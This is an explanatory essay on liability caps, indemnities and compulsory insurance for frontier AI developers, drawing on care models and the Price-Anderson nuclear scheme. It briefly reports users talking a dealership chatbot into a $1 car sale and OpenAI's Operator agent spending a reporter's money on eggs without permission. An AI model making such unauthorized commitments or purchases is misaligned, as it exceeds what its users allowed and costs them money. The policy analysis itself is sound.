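# Liability caps and indemnities for frontier AI developers and their suppliers

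## What caps, indemnities and exemptions do to the cost of an accident

A firm that is legally responsible for an injury ordinarily owes the victim the whole loss, but statutes and contracts often change that. A liability cap limits how much the firm must pay. An indemnity is a promise by another party, such as a customer or a government, to pay what the firm owes to those it harms. Other rules bar lawsuits altogether or excuse firms from fines. Governments have granted such protections to nuclear operators, military contractors, rocket companies and doctors, and since 2025 American legislators have proposed them for companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Supporters expect the protections to keep fear of lawsuits from holding back a useful technology. Critics reply that firms will spend less on preventing accidents if they don't have to pay for them.

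The argument matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a serious accident involving one of their models could cost more than the company owns.

### The firms behind an AI product and the law they face

Several firms usually contribute to one AI product. A chip maker supplies the processors, and a hosting provider, often a cloud company, stores the model or runs it for others. The developer trains the model, and a fine-tuner may train it further, which changes its behaviour. A deploying business then offers the result to its customers. Lawyers call a firm a component supplier if its part, software or service goes into another firm's product, and a developer can be one too. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) recounts that in December 2023 users talked a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot into agreeing to sell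 a car worth about $70,000 for $1. The dealership had deployed the chatbot, but OpenAI had developed ChatGPT, which powered it.

Under negligence, a firm owes damages only for harm it caused by failing to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it owes them even if it was careful. Product liability, the law on injuries from defective products, can make a manufacturer liable without proof of carelessness, but American courts have typically treated software as a service rather than a product and kept it outside those rules. Haykel doubts that this treatment suits AI agents, systems that act on their own to reach a goal, because they can do damage directly. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite safeguards OpenAI had built to prevent such purchases.

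A victim in the United States must also prove causation and often that the firm could have foreseen the injury, which is hard when a developer, a deployer and a user all contributed to it. In four states and the District of Columbia, a plaintiff who is even one per cent at fault recovers nothing. Most other states reduce the award in proportion to the plaintiff's fault, and 33 of them bar any award once that fault reaches 50 or 51 per cent. The reporter had logged Operator into his grocery account, so a court might have found him partly at fault.

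When more than one firm is responsible, joint and several liability lets the victim collect the whole loss from any one of them. The firm that paid may then have a right, called recourse, to recover money from the others. Some statutes instead use channelling, which directs all claims, or their cost, to one firm so that its suppliers do not pay.

Damages go to the victim and grow with the harm, whereas a fine goes to the state as punishment for breaking a rule. A firm can owe a fine even if nobody was hurt.

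### Who pays under each kind of protection

| Protection | What it does | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Sets a maximum on the firm's payment | The firm up to the cap, and victims above it unless the state steps in |
| Indemnity | Obliges one party to pay what another owes | The party that made the promise, if it has the money |
| Liability shield | Bars a type of lawsuit, usually on conditions | Victims and their own insurers |
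| Safe harbour | Gives legal protection to a firm that meets stated requirements | Victims, if the firm meets the requirements; otherwise the firm |
| Penalty exemption | Excuses a firm from fines for breaking a safety rule | The firm still owes damages, and the state gives up the fine |

An indemnity leaves the victim's claim intact and changes only who pays it. Its value is therefore limited by the wealth of the party that gives it. If a developer with $20 billion promises to cover its chip supplier against a $100 billion claim, the supplier remains exposed for $80 billion. Firms also use cross-waivers, in which each party to a project bears its own losses and gives up claims against the others. Weil and Arnold (2025), in their comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, favour giving developers, intermediaries and users wide freedom to divide liability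 by contract, except for harm to outsiders, who never had the chance to bargain.

### The care model and the judgment-proof problem

Economists study these rules with a simple model of a firm that can spend money on preventing accidents. The firm picks the level of care that makes its expected yearly cost as low as possible:

x + p(x) × min(H, A, L)

Here x is the firm's yearly spending on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, H is the harm, A is the firm's assets and L is the cap. After an accident the firm pays min(H, A, L), the smallest of the three amounts, because it can't pay more than it owns and doesn't have to pay more than the harm or the cap. Society as a whole bears x + p(x) × H. When A or L is below H, the sum the firm minimises leaves out part of the harm.

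Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, states that a firm should spend on care until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, or 1 = −p′(x)H. A firm with assets smaller than the harm spends only until the last dollar saves it one dollar of expected payments, or 1 = −p′(x)A. Because each extra dollar of care prevents less expected harm than the one before, that firm spends too little on care.

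Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it owes more in damages than its assets and insurance can cover, so even a rich firm can be judgment-proof if the harm is large enough. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, first formally analyzed how this affects the care a party takes. In his illustration, someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability exactly like one that creates $30,000, since he loses everything either way. Such a party may take too little care, or take up an activity that does more harm than good. For example, an electric utility worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because the most it can lose is $100 million. Shavell proved that under strict liability a party with very low assets takes no care, and that above some point care rises with assets.

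### A worked example

Suppose an accident with an AI model would cause $100 billion of harm and the developer has assets of $20 billion. If the developer takes no special care, the chance of the accident is 1 per cent a year. Spending $80 million a year lowers it to 0.5 per cent, and $400 million a year lowers it to 0.1 per cent. The developer is strictly liable. All the figures are invented, and the table gives the developer's expected yearly cost in millions of dollars.

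| The most the firm can lose | No care | $80m of care | $400m of care | The firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the harm ($100bn) | 1,000 | 580 | 500 | $400m |
| Its assets ($20bn) | 200 | 180 | 420 | $80m |
| A cap of $5bn | 50 | 105 | 405 | No care |
| A cap of $50bn, with compulsory insurance priced by risk | 500 | 330 | 450 | $80m |

A firm that pays for all the harm from an accident has the same costs as society, so it spends the socially optimal $400 million on care. A firm that can lose only its assets spends $80 million, because spending another $320 million would lower its expected payments by just $80 million. This makes the accident five times as likely as it would be under full liability.

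With the $5 billion cap, the developer no longer has a financial reason to spend $80 million on care, because doing so would reduce its expected damages by only $25 million. Its expected cost is $50 million a year, which is $130 million less than the $180 million it would face with its assets at stake. Victims' expected uncompensated loss rises by $550 million a year, from $400 million (a 0.5 per cent chance of $80 billion) to $950 million (a 1 per cent chance of $95 billion).

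Lowering the cap reduces care in steps. With these figures, the firm takes no care if it can lose less than $16 billion, spends $80 million if it can lose between $16 billion and $80 billion, and spends $400 million only above that. Lowering a cap from $70 billion to $30 billion would therefore shift a great deal of loss onto victims without changing safety spending, while lowering it from $20 billion to $10 billion would end that spending. Real precautions come in finer steps than these three, but the effect of a cap still depends on which precautions it makes unprofitable, so a legislator who does not know what they cost cannot predict the effect from the size of the cap.

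A cap also affects whether the firm goes ahead with the activity. The developer with $20 billion at stake faces a cost of $180 million a year, so it would release a model that earns it $300 million. If the model's total benefit is also $300 million, the release is a net loss to society, because care and expected harm together come to $580 million.

A $50 billion cap alone would change nothing for this developer, which has only $20 billion to lose. The value of min(H, A, L) is $20 billion with or without the cap. The cap would matter only if the law also required the firm to hold insurance, because the cap would then set how much cover the firm must buy.

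### What insurance adds

The developer would not buy that cover voluntarily. Insurance up to $50 billion would raise its yearly cost from $180 million to $330 million, and the extra $150 million would pay for damages that it could otherwise escape through bankruptcy. Shavell gives the example of the man who owns $30,000. If he insured against the full $100,000, 70% of his premium would cover losses that he would never have paid. This is the argument for making insurance compulsory.

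In the last row of the table, the insurer sees how much care the developer takes and charges accordingly. The premium for the full $50 billion is $500 million a year if the developer spends nothing on care, $250 million if it spends $80 million and $50 million if it spends $400 million. The developer still chooses $80 million, the same as without insurance, because going up to $400 million would cost another $320 million and save only $200 million in premiums. It would spend $400 million only if the insured amount exceeded $80 billion. However, victims can now collect up to $50 billion instead of $20 billion, and the developer carries more of the expected harm when it decides whether to release the model.

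All this depends on the premium varying with the developer's care. Suppose the insurer charges $250 million whatever the developer does. The developer's total cost is then $250 million with no care, $330 million with $80 million of care and $650 million with $400 million, so it takes none. Expected claims double to $500 million and the insurer must raise the premium to match, but the new premium does not vary with care either, so the developer still has no reason to spend on it. Shavell warned that in this case a utility worth $200 million with a compulsory $1 billion policy might skimp on inspections and training that it would have paid for if its own $200 million were at risk.

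*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists several ways insurers can limit the damage, including inspecting the policyholder, making cover conditional on safety practices and leaving part of each loss with the firm. If the developer had to pay the first $20 billion of any claim itself, it would spend $80 million on care even with a flat premium for the rest. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also observes that governments struggle to price risk. He cites the Price-Anderson Act, the American statute on nuclear accidents, which charged essentially flat rates for public cover.

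Insurance also cannot make up for liability that a statute has removed. Weil and Arnold stress that a firm that expects to owe nothing has no reason to insure, and that the premium for a compulsory policy would no longer track the risk. The same holds for a partial limit. If the law caps the developer's liability at $5 billion, an insurer that prices the risk accurately will charge the developer $50 million, $25 million or $5 million depending on how much care it takes, and the developer will again take none.

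Shavell also considered how much insurance the law should require. For individuals, the best amount may be less than the full harm, since some people could not afford the premium for an activity that is worth more than it costs. Firms can borrow against their expected profits, so he concludes that full cover is desirable for them if insurers can observe how much care they take. That condition is hard to meet for catastrophic AI accidents because insurers have little experience of the risk. Trout also notes that ordinary policies typically exclude catastrophic losses.

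### Negligence and safe harbours

Negligence gives developers a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that takes reasonable care owes nothing. Suppose that courts treat $400 million of care as reasonable. A developer that complies has a yearly cost of $400 million, compared with $580 million or $1 billion for a fully solvent developer that falls short. Negligence also works for some firms that cannot pay for all the harm, and Shavell showed that it leads firms to take proper care at a lower level of wealth than strict liability does. In the example, a developer complies once it has $64 billion to lose under negligence, compared with $80 billion under strict liability.

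The developer with $20 billion still ignores the standard, because complying would cost it $400 million, while spending $80 million on care brings its total cost to $180 million. If its liability is capped at $5 billion, it takes no care under either rule. Negligence also depends on a court being able to determine what reasonable care is, and Haykel points out that AI development has no settled standards to measure a firm against.

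The advantage of negligence also depends on Shavell's assumption that care takes effort, which does not use up the money available to pay victims. A later paper, *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, finds that when care costs money, a judgment-proof party takes more care under strict liability than under negligence. This is because some of the money that a firm facing bankruptcy spends on care would otherwise have gone to victims, so care costs the firm less. Shavell accepts this but adds that the effect shrinks as accidents become rarer. In the example, the effect is worth about $0.4 million a year, too little to change any choice.

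A safe harbour resembles a negligence rule whose standard legislators write in advance. If the stated requirements cost $80 million and compliance ends all liability, both the developer with $20 billion and a developer rich enough to pay for the whole harm will meet them. The richer firm will then take less care than under full liability, when it would have spent $400 million, because nothing rewards it for going beyond the list. Weil and Arnold object to safe harbours for AI on this ground, especially when the requirements are as light as disclosure and outside verification. Haykel presents the case in favour, which is that companies free from the threat of lawsuits would have stronger reasons to let auditors see how they work, so that problems come to light before anyone is hurt. In the example, a safe harbour can raise safety if the required measures are better than what liability would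 have produced, a condition that is easy to meet for a firm that would otherwise take no care.

### What the care model leaves out

If an accident bankrupts a firm, its owners lose the profits they expected in later years as well as its present assets. Trout reports theoretical work in which the motive to avoid bankruptcy raises care, sometimes above the efficient level, when accidents are the main threat to the company. If the developer's owners expect future profits worth more than $60 billion today, on top of its $20 billion in assets, they have over $80 billion to lose and will pay for $400 million of care. The same motive lowers care when the main threat is failure in the market, because safety spending makes that failure more likely. Where accidents are the main threat, a low cap removes this reason to take care, because a developer that owes at most $5 billion will survive the accident.

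Trout finds little evidence that the judgment-proof problem applies to the major AI developers and thinks that other distortions matter more. But he accepts that insolvency limits what even wealthy firms pay after a large enough catastrophe, so the problem remains for the most extreme harms. The problem is clearer among small firms. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes providers of AI legal services as a classic case because many are young companies with little money, and they often limit their liability by contract as well.

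Reputation gives a firm a reason to make its product safer for customers even without lawsuits, because buyers pay less for a product they know is risky. Third parties have no such influence. A cap on their claims therefore weakens the firm's incentive to prevent harm more than an equal cap on customers' claims would, provided that the customers understand the risk.

Competition can strengthen or weaken a company's incentive to invest in safety. Safety research is expensive at the outset and rivals can copy the results, which discourages any one company from paying for it. Trout sees both this problem and a race for market share among frontier developers. He adds that managers who hold a post for a few years and answer to investors every quarter have weak reasons to prevent a very rare disaster. Firms may also expect a government rescue, which acts like a liability cap even though it isn't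 written into law.

Regulation and criminal law can create incentives for care that damages do not. A regulator can require the $400 million of care directly, if it knows which precautions to require. Shavell notes that a firm complying with such rules still does not pay for the harm it causes, so it may do too much of a risky activity. Prison can deter people who have no assets to lose, though it is costly to impose. Fines, like damages, deter less when a firm cannot pay them, but insurance generally does not cover criminal fines and some civil penalties, so a solvent firm pays those itself. An exemption from penalties removes that incentive without changing victims' claims.

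A cap may still be reasonable in some cases. Weil and Arnold, who argue for liability, allow that limits may make sense where injuries are common even with proper care, as in medicine, because courts will often blame firms that did nothing wrong. They see extreme AI risks as the opposite case, where accidents are rare and the trigger for liability is clear.

### Which firm should carry the cost

When several firms contribute to a product, the law must also decide who is liable. A common guide, the least-cost avoider principle, places liability on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Haykel argues that for AI agents this is often the developer, which controls the system's design, training data and safety measures, while users have little expertise or control. Trout describes growing agreement among scholars on this point, with various caveats.

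The party that could have prevented an accident most cheaply can differ from one accident to the next. Only OpenAI could have repaired the safeguards that failed when Operator bought the eggs. The Chevrolet dealership had put a nearly unmodified ChatGPT on its website, and restricting it to questions about cars might have been a cheap precaution for the dealership or for whoever set up the chatbot. A fine-tuner that strips out a model's refusals of dangerous requests could have left them in place at no cost.

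The party that could prevent an accident at the lowest cost may be unable to pay for the harm. A fine-tuner with few assets has little to fear from a lawsuit, even if it could easily have prevented the harm. One remedy is vicarious liability, which makes one party liable for harm caused by another, as employers are for their employees. Shavell finds that this improves care when the liable party can observe what the other is doing, because it will then insist on precautions in their contract. A hosting provider that can see how a fine-tuner changes a model might insist on such precautions. A chip maker that sold the processors years earlier probably could not, and making it liable would provide more money for victims but improve safety little.

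On this reasoning, channelling all claims to the developer makes sense if only the developer could have prevented the accident. It also stops victims from claiming against the suppliers' assets, so compensation depends on the developer's own assets and insurance.

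## Nuclear power: capped liability, pooled insurance and protected suppliers

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has channelled the cost of US reactor accidents to the owner of the plant. The Act also caps liability, makes insurance compulsory and obliges all reactor owners to share the cost of a serious accident.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the general view in the 1950s was that nuclear power would not become a business unless the law limited the liability of utilities and reactor suppliers. A utility could lose everything it owned in one accident. A reactor maker earned its money on the sale but could have faced claims for as long as the plant ran. Insurers had almost no past accidents from which to calculate a premium, and the worst case could cost more than any one of them could pay. A cap limited how much insurers could lose. Making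 only one firm liable also helped them, because otherwise the owner, the reactor maker and the builder would each have needed a policy, and a single accident could have led to claims on all three.

### How the scheme pays a claim

The owner must hold an insurance policy for each site, which pays first, up to $500 million, the most that insurers currently offer. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that sells the policy, applies this limit to the policy's whole lifetime rather than to each accident. The policy covers injury, property damage and the living costs of people who have to evacuate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, puts the average premium at about $1.5 million a site in its July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

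If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owners of all large reactors share the excess equally, wherever the accident happened. They pay a retrospective premium, due only after an accident, of up to $158 million per reactor. The pool contains 95 reactors, made up of the 94 licensed reactors counted in the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) and San Onofre 1 in California, which no longer operates but still takes part. If a court finds that the damage may exceed both layers, the owners pay a surcharge of up to 5 per cent.

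| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Site policy | Insurers | $0.50bn |
| Retrospective premium | Owners of 95 reactors, $158.0m each | $15.01bn |
| Surcharge | The same owners, $7.9m each | $0.75bn |
| Total | | $16.26bn |

The total is also the liability cap. It changes with the number of reactors and is adjusted for inflation every five years. In the mid-2000s, the U.S. *Senate Report 109-99* put it at about $10.7 billion. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, which would raise the cap by about $0.5 billion if they all joined the pool.

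Suppose an accident causes $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and reactor owners owe the remaining $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each of the 95 reactors. The law limits an owner's payments to $24.7 million per reactor a year, so full payment takes just over four years. If the damage used up the whole second layer, it would take more than six. The yearly limit protects owners from financial strain but makes victims wait longer. Once payments exceed 15 per cent of the fund, a federal district court must approve a plan that sets priorities among the claims.

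If damage exceeds the cap, the act commits Congress to review the accident and do what is necessary for "full and prompt compensation to the public", as quoted in the Senate report. The act does not say where the money would come from, so victims have a political promise that they cannot enforce.

Owners of reactors below 100 megawatts of electric capacity need at most $74 million of insurance and pay no retrospective premium. The federal government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million, so it carries at least $486 million of the risk. The act contains a separate indemnity for companies that run Energy Department nuclear sites.

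In 2024 Congress extended the deadline for bringing new reactors into the scheme by 40 years, to 31 December 2065. Reactors already in the scheme keep their cover for as long as they operate.

### Why reactor makers do not pay

Owners must accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public. If the release is severe enough to count as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", they also give up most of their legal defences, so their liability is close to strict. A manufacturer whose faulty valve caused the release would not pay the public's claims, because the owner's cover pays them.

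This is simple for victims, who don't have to find out which of dozens of suppliers was at fault. But it can weaken safety, because the manufacturer may be the only firm that could have corrected the valve cheaply. The owner can demand a better valve before buying the reactor, but its exposure above the site policy is about $166 million per reactor, so the risk of damage to the public gives it only limited reason to pay for one.

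The main international treaties, the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, make the operator the only party that victims can sue. An operator that has paid can recover the money only from a supplier whose contract allows it or from an individual who meant to cause the damage.

India departed from this practice in 2010. Its Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act required the operator of a large reactor to pay victims up to 15 billion rupees, whether or not it had been negligent. Section 17(b) then let the operator recover the money from a supplier that had delivered defective equipment or substandard services, whatever the contract said. Norton Rose Fulbright's *SHANTI Act*, a law firm's analysis, calls the suppliers' exposure open-ended and a key reason foreign reactor companies were reluctant to enter India. Only state-owned companies could run nuclear plants at the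 time (World Nuclear News, *India's Lok Sabha passes SHANTI atomic energy bill*), so in practice the rule determined whether the Indian state or a manufacturer would bear the loss from a faulty part.

*The Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India Act* (2025), from India's Ministry of Law and Justice, received the president's assent on 20 December 2025. Known as the SHANTI Act, it repeals the 2010 law and lets private companies run reactors. The Indian Express' *Why SHANTI Act’s nuclear liability limits are under Supreme Court scrutiny* reports that Section 16 allows recourse only if a contract provides for it or if someone intended to cause nuclear damage, which brings India into line with the treaties. An operator with enough bargaining power can still write recourse into the contract, so CSIS's *Back in Play* slightly overstates the change when it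 describes supplier liability as removed.

The act also doubles the highest operator cap to 30 billion rupees, but this applies only to reactors with more than 3,600 megawatts of thermal power. For reactors up to 150 megawatts, the cap is 1 billion rupees. The government pays the rest up to 300 million Special Drawing Rights, an International Monetary Fund accounting unit worth a little over a dollar, and beyond that nobody owes anything. The low caps also weaken operators' contractual recourse against suppliers. If an operator can owe the public at most 1 billion rupees, it gains no more from a supplier's promise to cover 5 billion than from a promise to cover 1 billion, although a defective part could do 5 billion rupees of harm to the people nearby.

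The law's final effect remains uncertain. Its provisions take effect on dates that the government announces, and Mondaq's *India’s Electricity Sector Quarterly Round-Up July-September 2026* (2026) records draft rules of 14 August 2026. Petitioners have challenged the caps in the Supreme Court, arguing that protected operators will take less care. Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court agrees to examine plea on SHANTI Act* reports that in May 2026 the judges called the caps a matter of fiscal policy that they would not second-guess. The Indian Express' *Are courts precluded from granting fair compensation for nuclear mishaps* reports that in August the chief justice said a cap set by Parliament "does not bar the courts". These were comments during hearings, not rulings. If courts can award victims more than the statute provides, the state might have to pay the difference, as the judges suggested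 in May.

American suppliers bear one small cost under international rules. The United States belongs to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, whose member countries contribute money when a national scheme runs short. A 2007 statute makes American nuclear suppliers fund the country's contribution, though in early 2025 the Energy Department was still working on the formula for dividing it among them.

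### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners neither pay for harm above it nor insure against it. Supporters answer that victims get a secure source of money at little cost to the taxpayer. The Congressional Research Service sets out both positions without putting a number on the subsidy. Its yearly value for one reactor is roughly

p × (H − L)

where p is the yearly chance of an accident that exceeds the cap, H is the harm and L is the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. An American accident at one reactor with $90 billion of harm would leave about $74 billion above the cap. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100,000 a year, the subsidy is worth about $740,000 per reactor. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $7.4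 million, or about five times the average premium for a whole site. Both probabilities are invented for illustration. Severe accidents are too rare to measure the true one closely, so any estimate of the subsidy depends heavily on the probability that its author assumes.

The number of reactors in an accident also matters. At Fukushima, three reactors released radiation at the same time. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar American accident would be capped at $47.8 billion, because each reactor would draw separately on the second layer. At least $42 billion would still have no certain source of payment.

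### Three Mile Island and the question of safety

The largest test of the American scheme came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million of cover in place for the site by the time the governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave. Adjusters advanced families money for living costs and asked them to return what they didn't use, and families returned several thousand dollars. The insurers also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, the insurers had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC.

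The first layer therefore paid quickly in an emergency, although some litigation lasted 24 years. The second layer has never been used, because no American accident has done more damage than the site policy could cover. If it is ever needed, reactor owners might struggle to pay. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 review by the audit office of Congress, examined the insurance rules for reactors that belong to limited liability companies, whose owners generally don't have to cover the company's debts.

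It is harder to tell whether the scheme made reactors safer. The owner at fault pays little more than other reactor owners for damage to the public. In the $10 billion accident above, the owner of the damaged reactor pays $100 million, the same as the owner of a reactor across the country. In the care model, a company with one reactor has about $166 million to lose from such claims, however large the harm. The risk of losing the reactor and its income is a much stronger reason for care, and the cap doesn't reduce that loss.

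In a blog post on insurance and safety, Reddy argues that the retrospective premium gave each owner a stake in the safety of every other plant, and that this was part of why the industry created its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). This is plausible, but Reddy gives no data for it. An owner with one reactor would save only about one ninety-fifth of the payments avoided when another plant becomes safer, so it would have little reason to act alone but more reason to help set up a common body.

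Trout (2024) reports in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that American Nuclear Insurers regularly sends specialised engineers to inspect plants and shares its reports and recommendations with the owners. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) also inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout cites Joseph Rees's 1996 book *Hostages of Each Other*, which judged INPO very effective. When INPO's warnings to one utility about its plant did not work, INPO took the unusual step of showing them to the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

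That episode is evidence of INPO's influence, which depended heavily on the regulator. The board had reason to act because the NRC also knew of the warnings. INPO's hold on its members also depends on regulation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required owners to carry insurance for stabilising and decontaminating their own sites, now at least $1.06 billion each. The only company that sells this cover, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is owned by the utilities it insures and requires them to join INPO. Membership is therefore compulsory in practice, but because of a safety regulation and insurance on the owners' property, not because of the liability cap or the retrospective premium.

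The separate effect of the liability insurers' inspections is unknown, because American plants have been overseen by the regulator, the insurers and INPO at the same time. There is no comparable group of plants that the insurers did not inspect. Inspections also do not guarantee safety by themselves. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, cite research on Japan before Fukushima which found that officials and companies followed formal safety procedures while overlooking uncomfortable facts. On this evidence, the American scheme can compensate victims of a modest accident, but its contribution to safety is largely inferred from the incentives it creates.

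### A nuclear-style law for AI

Trout (2024) proposes copying the scheme for companies that train frontier models. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A statute might define these events by the money lost, the type of technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon), or what was harmed (such as a power grid).

The developer would be strictly liable for these events, although it could argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the event or had failed to limit the damage afterwards. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could not sue the developer's suppliers or customers. It would also be capped, and developers would have to insure against it.

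Trout gives two main reasons for the insurance requirement. The first is that developers are judgment-proof to some extent, though in his 2025 work he doubts this except for the most extreme harms. The second is that he expects the developers that most underestimate the danger to move fastest and so lead the market. A premium would make them pay every year for a risk they might otherwise ignore. He also hopes that insurers would inspect developers and lobby for stricter safety rules.

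The Price-Anderson cap equals the insurance and retrospective premiums that the nuclear industry can provide, whereas Trout would set his cap well above what a developer could pay from its own resources and use insurance to cover the difference. As in the earlier worked example, victims could then collect more, but the developer would take more care only if doing so lowered its premium.

### Does care stop responding at $200 billion?

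Trout argues that a cap much higher than about $200 billion would probably lead developers to reduce their activity rather than take more care. He presents $200 billion as an example and offers no data to support it. The nuclear record can't be used to test the figure, because the Price-Anderson cap is about one twelfth as high and no American accident has come near that cap.

The care model can at least show what would have to be true. Suppose that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 per cent if the developer takes no care, and that every $100 million of yearly spending halves it:

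p(x) = 0.01 × 2^(−x/100)

with x in millions of dollars. The developer bears the full amount up to the cap L, partly through a premium that follows its care exactly. It spends until the last dollar saves one dollar of expected payments, so 1 = −p′(x)L. With L also in millions, this gives

x = 100 × log₂(0.0000693 × L)

The developer spends $279 million a year with a cap of $100 billion, $379 million with a cap of $200 billion and $479 million with a cap of $400 billion. Each doubling of the cap adds $100 million a year, as long as the cap stays below the possible harm.

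On these assumptions, Trout is right that care rises slowly as the cap rises, since doubling a $200 billion cap raises spending on care by only about a quarter, or $100 million. But the extra spending is still worthwhile, because it halves the chance of the disaster. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, that prevents about $360 million of expected harm a year.

His claim would hold if developers had already taken every available precaution, so that spending more would not improve safety. That may be true at a given moment for some dangers that nobody yet knows how to control. It is less likely over several years, because a company with more at stake has more reason to pay for research into new precautions. The claim would also hold if insurers charged the same premium whatever the developer did, but then raising liability would stop increasing care at a level far below $200 billion.

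Less activity may also be desirable, because the expected harm from some models may exceed their benefits. Trout wants to keep premiums affordable because he expects frontier AI to bring benefits that developers can't charge for. Those benefits are a reason for a lower cap only if they exceed the harm that the cap leaves out of the premium.

The more immediate difficulty is finding the money. After more than six decades of experience, private insurers offer $500 million in coverage for a nuclear site, and a $200 billion loss would be 400 times that. Trout suggests developers might insure one another, as the utilities do. But the nuclear pool spreads its losses over 95 reactors. If five developers shared a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe $40 billion, and some might be unable to pay.

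### How a frontier model differs from a reactor

Nuclear insurers also began with few accidents to learn from. Trout points out that they model how an accident could unfold instead of relying on loss data, and he expects AI insurers to do the same. Reddy doubts that this would be as easy for AI. Reactor designs changed slowly, and physics limited how they could fail. But nobody understands the failures of AI models well, and the models change so quickly that an insurer might be covering a very different one within months of inspecting it.

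AI losses may also occur together, and a pooled insurance fund works badly if its members need it at the same time. A reactor accident starts at one site, and the other 94 reactors in the pool can usually keep earning money to pay for it. Thousands of businesses can use the same AI model, so a single flaw may injure people in many places within hours. Competing developers use similar methods, so a weakness in one company's model may exist in another's.

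A reactor stays in one place, and its owner needs a licence to run it. By contrast, once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy the model. The developer can't recall the copies, and its insurer can't inspect what people do with them. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a freely available American model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the clearer target for a lawsuit, and the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

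An exclusive liability rule would settle that question by making the developer pay, at least when the harm was catastrophic. It would also protect a fine-tuner that deliberately removed the model's safeguards, unless the statute made an exception. The nuclear treaties allow recourse against individuals who intended the damage, but a fine-tuner may be reckless without intending harm. Protecting it would remove the threat of a lawsuit from the party that could most easily have prevented the accident.

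Price-Anderson cover includes damage from theft and sabotage. Kierans and colleagues argue from nuclear practice that AI companies, too, should be liable for harm that others do with their systems. But AI developers sell access to the public, whereas plant owners keep strangers away from the fuel. Injuries are also easier to trace to a reactor than to a model. Reddy notes that if a chatbot's answer were one of several steps towards a biological attack, a court might not accept that the answer had caused the deaths. Strict liability wouldn't help those victims, because they would still have to prove causation.

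Kierans and colleagues draw on the same scheme in proposing that a federal body certify AI developers' safety practices, with liability caps to attract companies to join voluntarily. They acknowledge that a cap leaves the danger itself unchanged. The nuclear example only partly supports their idea, because reactor owners did not choose high safety standards in return for a cap. They need an NRC licence with or without one, and the insurance is compulsory.

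Reddy and Tran also disagree about government cover for the largest losses. Reddy thinks AI insurance would need it for events such as an engineered pandemic, which no private fund could pay for. Tran questions whether taxpayers should carry a private company's technological risk when the product doesn't clearly benefit the public the way vaccination does. The American nuclear scheme never fully resolved this issue, since it leaves the decision about losses above the cap to a future Congress. For AI, that decision could involve several governments, because many of the victims may live outside the developer's country. Tran warns that national compensation schemes are poorly suited to harm that crosses borders.

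## Government contractors: full indemnity and exemption from fines

Companies and universities run most of the US government's nuclear weapons plants and research laboratories under contracts with the Energy Department. If a contractor causes a nuclear accident, the department pays the victims. Commercial reactor owners buy insurance and share the cost of each other's accidents, but these contractors pay nothing towards their cover. Congress introduced fines for safety violations in 1988 to give contractors a financial reason to be careful, but it exempted some of the largest from paying them until 2005.

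### What the government promises to pay

The Price-Anderson Act provides this indemnity as well as the reactor scheme. Until 1988 the Department of Energy could choose whether to include the indemnity in a contract, and it covered at most $500 million. Congress then made it compulsory for all work with a risk of nuclear accident and raised the limit to several billion dollars. The limit reached about $13.7 billion in 2018, and the department's *Adjustment of Indemnification Amount for Inflation* (2023) updated it again. As with reactors, the limit also caps what victims can claim in court, and any further compensation depends on Congress.

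The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) says the indemnity also covers subcontractors, suppliers and anyone else legally liable for an accident in the United States arising from the department's work. A firm does not need a contract with the department to be covered. The 1957 Senate record gives the example of an aircraft company whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor. By the same logic, an AI developer whose software contributed to a nuclear accident at a weapons laboratory would be covered automatically.

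The cover applies even if the firm was grossly negligent or engaged in wilful misconduct. It excludes certain types of loss, such as losses from acts of war, employees' compensation claims and damage to property used in the activity that caused the accident. The accident must also result from the department's work. In a lawsuit pending in January 2023, the Cotter Corporation sought cover for claims over radioactive waste that it had acquired for its own business. The department replied that the claims did not qualify merely because the waste originally came from an old government contract.

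Indemnifying contractors for gross negligence protects victims, whose compensation would otherwise depend on what the worst contractors could afford to pay. A government could compensate victims and then recover the money from the grossly negligent contractor, but Congress has repeatedly refused to give the department that right.

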